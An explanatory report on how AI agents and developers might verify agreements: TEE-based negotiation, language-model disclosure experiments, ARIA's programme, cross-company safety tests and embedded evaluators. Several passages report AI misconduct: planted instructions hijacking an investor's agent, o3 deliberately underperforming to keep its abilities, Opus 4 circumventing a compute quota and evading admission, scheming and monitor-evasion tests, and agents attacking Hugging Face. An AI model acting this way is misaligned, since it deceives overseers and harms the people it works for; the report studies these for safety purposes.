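*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that don't share a random signal. It proves a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's move. In one three-player game, cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below one sixth. The theorem doesn't cover the war example, because the value of an offer there depends on whether the other side accepts it.

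### Obstacles for real agents

DiGiovanni and Clifton treat their framework as an ideal and say that no current human institution or AI system is as transparent and as able to commit as it requires. They raise three practical doubts.

In terms of the five claims, an agent must show that the code it shares is running and that the code's output decides what the agent does. The theorem assumes both. Even a valid hardware certificate can't show that an army will obey the program.

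Sharing the code may also reveal the private facts before any condition applies. If the code of country 2's agent contains the location of the weak point, country 1 can read it without submitting a device. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in modules, so that one side can reveal the code for its strategy and hide the code for its private information. This is easy in an ordinary program, which can store the location in a separate file, but much harder in a neural network, whose weights may mix strategy and knowledge.

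Their third doubt is that when different developers train agents independently, the agents' commitments may be implicit in their weights, and neither agent may be able to recognise the other's unless the developers deliberately coordinate. ϵGroundedFairSIRBot relaxes the need for identical devices, but how to build it with machine learning remains an open question. DiGiovanni and Clifton think learned strategies could replace its hard-coded parts, as they did in Hutter's 2021 work on simpler programs of the FairBot type.

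Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also object that revealing source code or whole strategies may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent proposes only its next action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, all the proposals become binding, and otherwise everyone chooses freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any agent reading another's code, and agents can learn to use it by trial and error. Something still has to enforce the commitments, and in the paper's games the simulated environment does. The method also wouldn't prevent the war, because the agents in the paper all see the same state of the world. If country 1 couldn't see the other army, it would have no reason to believe a proposal that asked for 0.7.

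### A sealed box in which copies inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box, so that sharing code doesn't leak private facts. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the agents' devices would do and disclose, and report only those results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents. The box needs no mediator because the agents and their copies make all the decisions.

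In the war example, the copy of country 1's agent could read that country 2's army is strong and that its weak point is in the north. If only an offer of 0.7 left the box, country 1 would learn that country 2 is strong, but not where to attack. Ordinary inspectors couldn't provide this partial disclosure.

The restriction on what leaves the box has to be very strict, because there are only two possible locations and a single bit is enough to reveal the right one. A copy could offer 0.700 for the north and 0.701 for the south, and both would look like legitimate offers. The sides could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on a short list of permitted results, such as 0.7 and 0.2, with one fixed result for each strength.

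The box also can't confirm that the copies are genuine or that their contents are true. Country 2 could load its copy with false records of a strong army, and reading the code more carefully wouldn't expose the lie. The folk theorem assumes that nobody can disclose a false type, and meeting that assumption for an army still requires inspectors on the ground or sensors that both sides trust. The box is much better suited to private facts that are digital, such as the design of an algorithm, because the copy can contain the thing itself instead of a description of it.

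DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building the box with cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. A trusted execution environment that both sides accept could do the same in hardware.

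## An inventor and an investor whose agents negotiate in sealed hardware

An inventor who needs money has to tell investors about the invention. Investors won't pay before they have seen the idea, and afterwards they don't need to, because they already know it. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. After he unveiled it, officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, which he received only decades later, after King George III intervened.

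The law only partly protects the inventor. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets the inventor sue an investor who misuses the idea, but the inventor first has to discover the misuse and prove it. A patent requires publication, and Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that competitors can then design around it. A 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver, cited by Stephenson and colleagues, found that many partnerships with investors never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

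Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which deletes everything if they don't reach a deal.

### One sale, without protection and with it

In the model, an invention is worth ω with the investor's backing and α₀ω without it, where α₀ is at most 1. The inventor shows the investor a part worth ω̂. The investor then either pays a price P for that part or uses it without paying.

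| | Inventor gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Investor takes the idea | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

Suppose the invention is worth $10 million with the investor's backing and $4 million without it, so α₀ is 0.4. If the inventor shows everything, the investor can take the whole $10 million and leave the inventor with nothing. If the inventor shows half, the investor takes $5 million, and the hidden half is worth $2 million to the inventor. Showing nothing leaves the inventor with $4 million, so the inventor shows nothing, and both sides miss out on the $6 million the investment would have added.

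The protected sale works as follows.

1. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the invention. Both agents run inside the TEE.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment.
4. If either agent walks away, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the session.

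The investor's agent can study the complete invention, but the investor learns it only by paying. Disclosure to the investor therefore depends on a completed deal, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices disclose information depending on the other side's program.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally. The inventor's share of the invention's value is then

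θ = (1 + α₀) / 2.

In the example, θ is 0.7 and the price is $7 million. The inventor ends up $3 million better off than without the deal, and the investor also gains $3 million. Disclosing less would reduce the value they divide, so full disclosure is the inventor's best choice as long as the TEE is secure enough for an invention of that value.

An inventor could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof that the invention has some valuable property. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. A proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel might attract a buyer who wants a forklift, but it doesn't rule out an elephant. Such a proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes.

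The program that enforces the deal only has to release everything or delete everything, so it can be short enough for both sides to read. But it can't control what the inventor does elsewhere. An inventor who promises exclusive rights could sell the same idea to a second investor through another TEE, so the last of the five claims, that no other agent undoes the promise, remains unproven.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

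TEEs have security flaws, and their providers could be tempted to steal a very valuable invention. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the encrypted invention among TEEs from several providers, so that at least k of them must collude to recover it. Let p_k be the probability that someone detects the collusion, and C the penalty for each provider. If they steal an invention worth ω, each gets ω/k when nobody notices. Stealing doesn't pay if

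(1 − p_k) · ω/k ≤ p_k · C,

which means that ω must not exceed

Φ = k · C · p_k / (1 − p_k).

If the invention is worth more than Φ, the inventor should reveal only a part worth Φ. This still leaves both sides better off than no disclosure.

Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate Φ for five providers, any three of which could together recover the invention. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a breach by one provider and a 4.4% chance of detecting one by three, because conspiracies are easier to notice. A detected breach would destroy the TEE business of each provider involved, which they value at $7.5 billion per provider. These assumptions give a Φ of about $1 billion.

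They call the assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. If working together didn't make the conspirators any easier to detect, p_k would be 1.5% and Φ about $340 million. The estimate also covers the theft of only one invention. Providers that host many negotiations could steal many at once, and the total value would have to stay below Φ.

The split protects the invention only while it stays in pieces, but an agent normally needs the whole text on one machine to read it. The providers could compute on the pieces jointly without assembling them, but for a large language model this is still far slower than ordinary computation. If the pieces are assembled on one machine, security again depends on a single manufacturer and on whoever has physical access. Stephenson and colleagues recommend extra safeguards against physical attacks. Schlegel and Sun note that NDAI agreements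 still face problems with compliance and leaks.

### When the agents make mistakes

Two simple rules limit how much a principal can lose if its agent makes a mistake. The investor's agent can't spend more than its budget, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share.

Suppose the investor in the example knows only that inventions of this kind are worth between nothing and $20 million. It sets the budget at $14 million, the fair price for an invention worth $20 million. The table shows what happens if its agent means to offer $7 million for the $10 million invention but makes an error.

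| Error | Result | Investor's gain | Inventor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$0.5 million | the inventor's agent rejects $6.5 million | 0 | $4 million |
| none | sale at $7 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| +$2 million | sale at $9 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| +$5 million | sale at $12 million | −$2 million | $12 million |
| +$10 million | the budget limits the price to $14 million | −$4 million | $14 million |

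Stephenson and colleagues calculate how large the errors can be before the investor loses money on average. If the inventor's share is 0.6, errors can reach 40% of the value of the best possible invention without a budget limit and 60% with one. At the example's share of 0.7, the same calculation gives 30% and 36%, so the budget limit helps much less when the inventor is in a stronger position.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the two rules preserve most of the gains from trade, which is hard to accept given their model. Any underpayment, however small, prevents the sale, so if errors are equally likely in both directions, half of all sales fail. The investor can reduce these failures by aiming a little high. If errors never exceed $0.5 million, an agent that aims for $7.5 million in the example always makes the purchase and gains $2.5 million on average. Aiming for exactly $7 million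 would yield only about $1.4 million on average. Stephenson and colleagues find that such a margin isn't worthwhile in their main calculation, where the errors are much larger.

The model also assumes that errors are random, but an inventor could profit by causing them. A dishonest inventor could hide instructions in the description of a worthless invention, as an applicant could in Bicakci's grant system, and persuade the investor's agent to pay its full budget of $14 million. The budget would still cap the loss, but an inventor who knew it would know how much they could take. An investor should keep the budget secret and, for a large purchase, probably have a second agent check the first one's valuation.

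An investor could also use its agent's budget as a threat, giving the agent only $4.5 million, slightly more than the inventor can earn alone, and hoping that the inventor's agent accepts. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the inventor's agent could respond by releasing only part of the invention, which would leave the investor no better off.

### Whether language models act on a certificate

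The theory assumes that the inventor's agent speaks freely once the negotiation is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether language models do this.

Bottazzi and Park first built a prototype app that judged whether two users were compatible and kept their profiles private unless they matched. The profiles varied too much for reliable scoring, so they turned to the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then move, with no element of chance. The secrets were the players' planned moves. Bottazzi and Park expected protected talks to produce more and stronger alliances. Instead, the language models formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary talks, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models didn't recognise the protection. The rules themselves may also have made alliances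 harder to build, because the TEE reveals nothing without a formal pact, which leaves no room for informal understandings.

Their main experiment used a simpler task. An investor's agent asks for the full technical details of an invention, and the inventor's agent writes one reply. The inventor's agent has a summary of the NDAI paper and an instruction to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. Bottazzi and Park varied the information it had about its surroundings:

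- a statement that it was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak
- a statement that it was in a TEE that would delete the messages if there was no deal
- the same statement, plus a tool that reported a valid certificate
- the same statement, plus a tool that reported a failed certificate

They ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four conditions five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed every proprietary detail). The table shows the average scores.

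| Model | No protection | Claim only | Certificate passes | Certificate fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
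| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| All ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

A failed certificate made every model reveal less than the claim alone did, by between 40% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 99% (Grok 4). A valid certificate raised the overall average by only 0.023 because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, with seven models revealing more and three revealing less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rises from 0.39 with the claim alone to 0.54 with a valid certificate.

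More than half of those two models' replies in that condition scored zero, while others revealed a lot. The models may not have distrusted the certificate, because a reply would also score zero if it reported that the check had passed but didn't answer the investor's question.

Bottazzi and Park measure how far each model relies on the certificate with an index,

(d₃ − d₂) / (|d₂ − d₁| + |d₃ − d₂|),

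where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are its average scores with no protection, with the claim alone and with a valid certificate. A value near 1 means that the certificate made most of the difference, and a value near 0 means that the claim did. Grok 3 scores 0.97, GPT-5.2 scores 0.09 and GPT-4o scores −0.81. The index ignores the size of the effect, though. Grok 3 comes out as almost entirely certificate-driven, but it still revealed little more than a quarter of the invention.

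A valid proof is therefore of little use to a principal whose agent can't weigh it. An inventor represented by Claude Opus 4.6 could pay for a TEE and obtain a perfect certificate, yet the agent could still reveal only a quarter of the invention in its reply. An inventor represented by GPT-5.2 risks revealing too much, because that model revealed 44% of the details even after the certificate had failed.

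Bottazzi and Park did not run the agents in a TEE, and the certificates were simulated text. A language model takes only text as input and would get the same message from a real check, so this matters less than it might seem. Repeating the experiment in a real TEE would be difficult, because the design prevents outsiders from reading the replies they would need to score.

The larger weakness is that the experiment uses disclosure to measure trust. An agent may trust the TEE completely and still reveal the invention gradually as a bargaining tactic, but the experiment scores only its first reply. One of the ten models under test also scored the replies.

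Bottazzi and Park call the models partly gullible because an unverified claim made them reveal more. But the claim was in the system prompt, which an agent's own principal normally writes, so believing it was fairly reasonable. The same claim from the investor's agent would have been a better test of gullibility. The models also didn't examine any signatures, because the tool reported whether the check had passed. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to the result of a check, not whether they can verify a certificate themselves.

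A fairly simple solution would be for the inventor to have ordinary software check the certificate before the agent receives the invention, and then to instruct the agent to disclose everything. The agent would no longer have to judge its surroundings. Someone would still have to test whether it follows the instruction, and newer models may behave differently from these ten. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models.

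### Britain's programme for contracts between agents

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, paid for Bottazzi and Park's work. Its Scaling Trust programme is a much larger attempt to let agents make agreements without relying on a shared platform or other intermediary. The programme's £49.8 million budget, given in ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), supports open-source tools, fundamental research and the Arena, a public competition in which agents will negotiate while others try to trick them.

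ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes NDAI agreements in its reading list and proposes contracts for "verifiable forgetting". A customer could show a lender their financial history and receive proof that the lender had deleted it after making a decision. Companies discussing a merger could share sensitive data in the same way. The proof must cover every copy, so it would work only if the data had never left the protected hardware.

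ARIA has also funded research on how agents write and enforce contracts. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes a project in which language-model agents that didn't trust each other negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and carry out their terms automatically. He says nobody can undermine this enforcement, but gives no figures. A smart contract, like the payment program that waits for a courier's confirmation, also depends on outside information. The project was one of several short exploratory studies. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists grants of up to £20,000 for each.

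Results from a newer benchmark are less encouraging. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested language-model agents bargain and write their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary prose to formal languages. Across a range of models, the agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. Many of the deals in which verification would matter most are unequal, including a sale in which only the inventor knows the idea.

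ARIA has a large budget for testing. It offered up to £10 million over as long as three years to build the Arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Scaling Trust Arena*, and it also plans a multi-million-pound prize pool. ARIA first expected to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but the launch is now due in early 2027, with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design as partners, according to its *Scaling Trust* page.

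Agents in the Arena will receive one score for completing their task and another for following their security rules. Red teams will compete solely to make other agents break those rules. In one possible challenge, agents earn points for finding the overlap between their private data and lose points if any agent learns more than that. In another, which is close to Arrow's problem, an automated laboratory has to securely teach a new method to a competitor it doesn't trust. ARIA describes these as ideas under consideration, so the final challenges may differ.

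ARIA acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography could also use it to collude against people. It hopes cryptography and secure hardware will allow progress on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". Bottazzi and Park's results suggest that this approach has limits, because the hardware can protect a secret but can't make an agent willing to share it. The Arena's two scores should expose this failure, since an agent that reveals nothing would do well on security and badly on its task. GPT-4o behaved roughly this way when its certificate was valid.

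## Developers that test each other's models and admit outside evaluators

ARIA wants agents to reach agreements without an intermediary. The companies that build the most capable models have so far instead let outsiders, including people from a competitor, test their models.

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. They exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings, and each released a report on 27 August.

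### What the two companies found

Both companies ran their tests through the API, on models that any developer could use. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models, which would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves and may not hold for products such as ChatGPT, which can add instructions and filters.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Much of the evidence came from an automated auditor built on Claude, which invented situations and played the user in more than a thousand long conversations. In one, the auditor posed as a partner in a wealth management firm, and GPT-4.1 agreed to move a cautious 68-year-old client's savings into risky funds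 that would raise the firm's yearly fees from about 1% to about 3%.

Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. Overall, they judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on misuse. When the system prompt encouraged it, both models gave detailed help with bombs and with planned attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users.

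OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI did | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | tried to extract a hidden password, and pressed the model to break its system prompt | kept the password every time, as o3 did, and followed the system prompt slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | disguised forbidden requests, for example as questions about the past | less robust than o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained most of the gap on one test |
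| False statements | asked factual questions without web access | gave few false answers, but declined to answer as many as 70% of questions |
| Scheming | staged 13 situations that tempt an agent to misbehave and lie about it, and ran each 100 times | Sonnet 4 schemed about as rarely as o3, and Opus 4 more often |

The scheming tests come closest to what a counterparty wants to know. In one of them, an agent can get access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and the testers see whether it keeps the promise when the tool would help. Averaged over all 13 situations, the two companies' models performed almost equally. But OpenAI developed nearly all of the situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude.

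### What neither company could see

An API gives no access to weights or training data, and neither company tested an unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so a newer model was already in use when the reports came out.

Anthropic also had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI's report quotes such text from o3, which planned to answer several questions wrongly on purpose after a prompt led it to believe that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored high. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning too, but often found Opus 4 harder to interpret. After Opus 4 used a loophole to get around a computing quota, it planned an explanation that avoided admitting this, but its reasoning didn't call the explanation a lie.

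A company also runs a rival's model less skillfully than its own. Anthropic's software presented tools to the OpenAI models in an unfamiliar text format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. In another test, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. A counterparty that relied on these scores alone would have concluded that the Claude models were much more dangerous.

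The exercise is useful evidence that two competitors can test each other's models without falling out, but weak evidence about whether either could check the other's promises. Neither had made any, and each controlled the other's access to its models. Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of their work because the tests take so much organising. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use may scale better, though a developer can then train its models on those materials.

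### Keeping both the model and the test secret

Schnabl and colleagues' enclave hides a company's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, had already tried this between separate organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which ran inside a trusted execution environment covering an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud.

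1. Each organisation kept its secret on its own server and provided a mock version, with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the mock versions, and submitted it with rules about who could see the result.
3. Both organisations read the program, could check the hardware's attestation, and signed their approval.
4. The model and the questions travelled encrypted to the protected machine, which ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and erased everything else.

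No real secrets were at stake because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would normally want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing the program and agreeing to it. Some asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. A real evaluation with thousands of questions and a long program would presumably take much longer to approve.

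The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but it couldn't show that either would trust the method with something valuable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test that used real secrets. Two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, put unpublished questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators didn't see the weights, and Google didn't see the questions or answers. However, the protected machines were in Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the hardware to keep their data from a company with physical access to the machines.

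### Evaluators who work inside the company

A blind test shows an evaluator how a model answers questions, but the evaluator needs to observe the company's work to learn how it trained the model or whether it follows its own safety rules.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers test each other's models and admit outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, both because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though the platform had nothing to do with their task.

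As a first step, Amodei proposes that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and then governments would coordinate worldwide.

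Access during training gives an evaluator much more evidence about where a model's behavior came from. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. If a model starts hiding its mistakes between the tenth and eleventh checkpoints, an evaluator can look at the data and rewards the developer used in that interval, rather than having to guess the cause from the finished model alone.

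Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, without waiting for other companies, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes their access as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (Outlook India).

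Anthropic's programme began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities and risks, received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

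Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

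OpenAI followed in November with a narrower programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
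- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on the task, assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Yet NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In Head Topics' repost of the story, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it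 expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. That shortfall matters a good deal to a counterparty. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its work as six weeks. If a company broke a promise for four weeks, starting at a random time of year, a six-week visit would overlap with the violation only about 19% of the time. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a check has to catch at least half of all cheats to deter them. The company also knows when the evaluators will leave, so it could wait until then to break its promise, and the evaluators would have to find the violation later in the records.

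### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's conditions require that an evaluator hold no stake in the company and not depend on it for money or operations.

METR meets the financial condition better than most auditors in other industries would. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An organisation that studies the most advanced models can do little without that access, and may hesitate to publish something that could stop a company from inviting it back. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which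 has ordinary commercial reasons to keep clients happy.

A company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The article appeared two days before Amodei's essay.

There is some evidence that METR will publish awkward findings. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward because Amodei had called for a slowdown less than two months before and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but used similar access, including staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models.

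Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the company redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to develop AI faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave a competitor with little more than METR's word for how it reached its conclusion.

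### What an evaluator can certify

Even a fully independent evaluator with an employee's access can support some statements much better than others.

| Statement | What the evaluator can examine | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This model passed these tests | the test program, every answer, and a hash of the weights | the model may have recognised the tests |
| The company followed its safety procedures | records, monitoring systems and interviews | staff may have acted outside the systems the evaluator can see |
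| This training run used the declared data and stopped on the agreed date | source code, data and checkpoints | the work may have continued under another name or on other machines |
| No other model exists | the projects the company discloses | an undisclosed project |
| The model has no hidden objective | training data, earlier checkpoints and comparison models | the evaluator may have missed it |

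The first three statements are about things that leave records. An evaluator on site can compare records from different systems, ask an engineer about a gap and notice if the answers conflict. To deceive the evaluator, the company would have to falsify several records consistently and keep everyone who knew quiet.

Access equal to an employee's can't settle the fifth claim that full verification requires, that no other model exists, because most employees of a large company don't know about every project. An evaluator would need a full account of the company's computing power, including rented machines, and would have to explain what each large block of it was used for. Still, embedded evaluators are the first arrangement so far that could gather much evidence about this claim, since they can look beyond the one agent that the company chose to show.

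Evaluators inside a company may also get training data and comparison models, which a rival searching for a hidden objective usually lacks, but their tools are no more reliable than the rival's. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, some models concluded from the situation that someone was evaluating their alignment, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

### A promise to pause that depends on a rival

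Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. Under the 2026 version, whether Anthropic pauses for lack of safeguards depends on its lead over competitors. A company far ahead can stop for a while without losing its lead, but if a competitor is close behind, a pause may only let a less careful developer get ahead.

The reasoning is sensible for one company, but it works badly when several adopt it. Suppose two developers would each pause only with a lead of at least six months, and one is two months ahead. Neither pauses, even if both would prefer a mutual pause. Each could promise to pause as long as the other does, but each would then have to check that the other had stopped.

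Published models don't reliably show how advanced a competitor is, because it may have a much better one that it hasn't released. With the payoffs used earlier, if pausing alone meant a loss of 20, pausing would be worthwhile only if a company were at least 91% confident that its rival had paused too.

METR now has people working at both companies. In principle, it could answer one agreed question for each of them, such as whether the other had carried out a training run above a certain size that month, and reveal nothing else. The sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would release a result in much the same way, using software instead of METR. METR's current terms with the companies don't provide for this. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees, and OpenAI's assessors have narrow assignments. Both companies would have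 to agree to the question, and METR would need broad enough access to each to answer it with confidence.

The two companies wouldn't need a court to enforce such a promise, because each could resume work when it learned that the other had. But evaluators would then have to report violations quickly. If they took two months to confirm a violation and negotiate redactions, the violator would gain two months of progress. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. For a joint pause, a confidential warning to the other company within days would be more useful than a careful public report.

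### The case for and against relying on third parties

An outside evaluator can see a company's secrets without revealing them to a competitor. In the 2025 exercise, anything Anthropic shared with its evaluator went to a competitor, OpenAI. People can also judge things that no short program could, such as whether safeguards were adequate or a delay was in good faith, so developers could make agreements about their conduct without first translating every term into code.

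Evaluators can grow too close to the companies they watch, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Rotating evaluators and funding them from outside the industry would reduce this risk, but the companies would also have to give up some control over which evaluators they admit.

Competition law is a separate obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to slow their products as an illegal restraint on competition. An evaluator that carries information between the rivals could add to the legal risk. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A single yes or no from an evaluator reveals less about a rival's plans than a direct exchange would, but it doesn't make the underlying agreement legal.

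Evaluators also cannot stop a training run. They can publish their findings, and customers, competitors or a government may then act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, doesn't change this because it is voluntary. OpenAI says its programme supports its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An audit law like the one in Illinois is different because the state can enforce it. But such a law protects the public, and a company could fully comply while breaking a private promise to a competitor about when to train its next model.

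*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes federal rules that would go further, requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Under the present arrangements, a company that wants to break a promise can first end the evaluators' access. Making embedded evaluators compulsory would remove that weakness.

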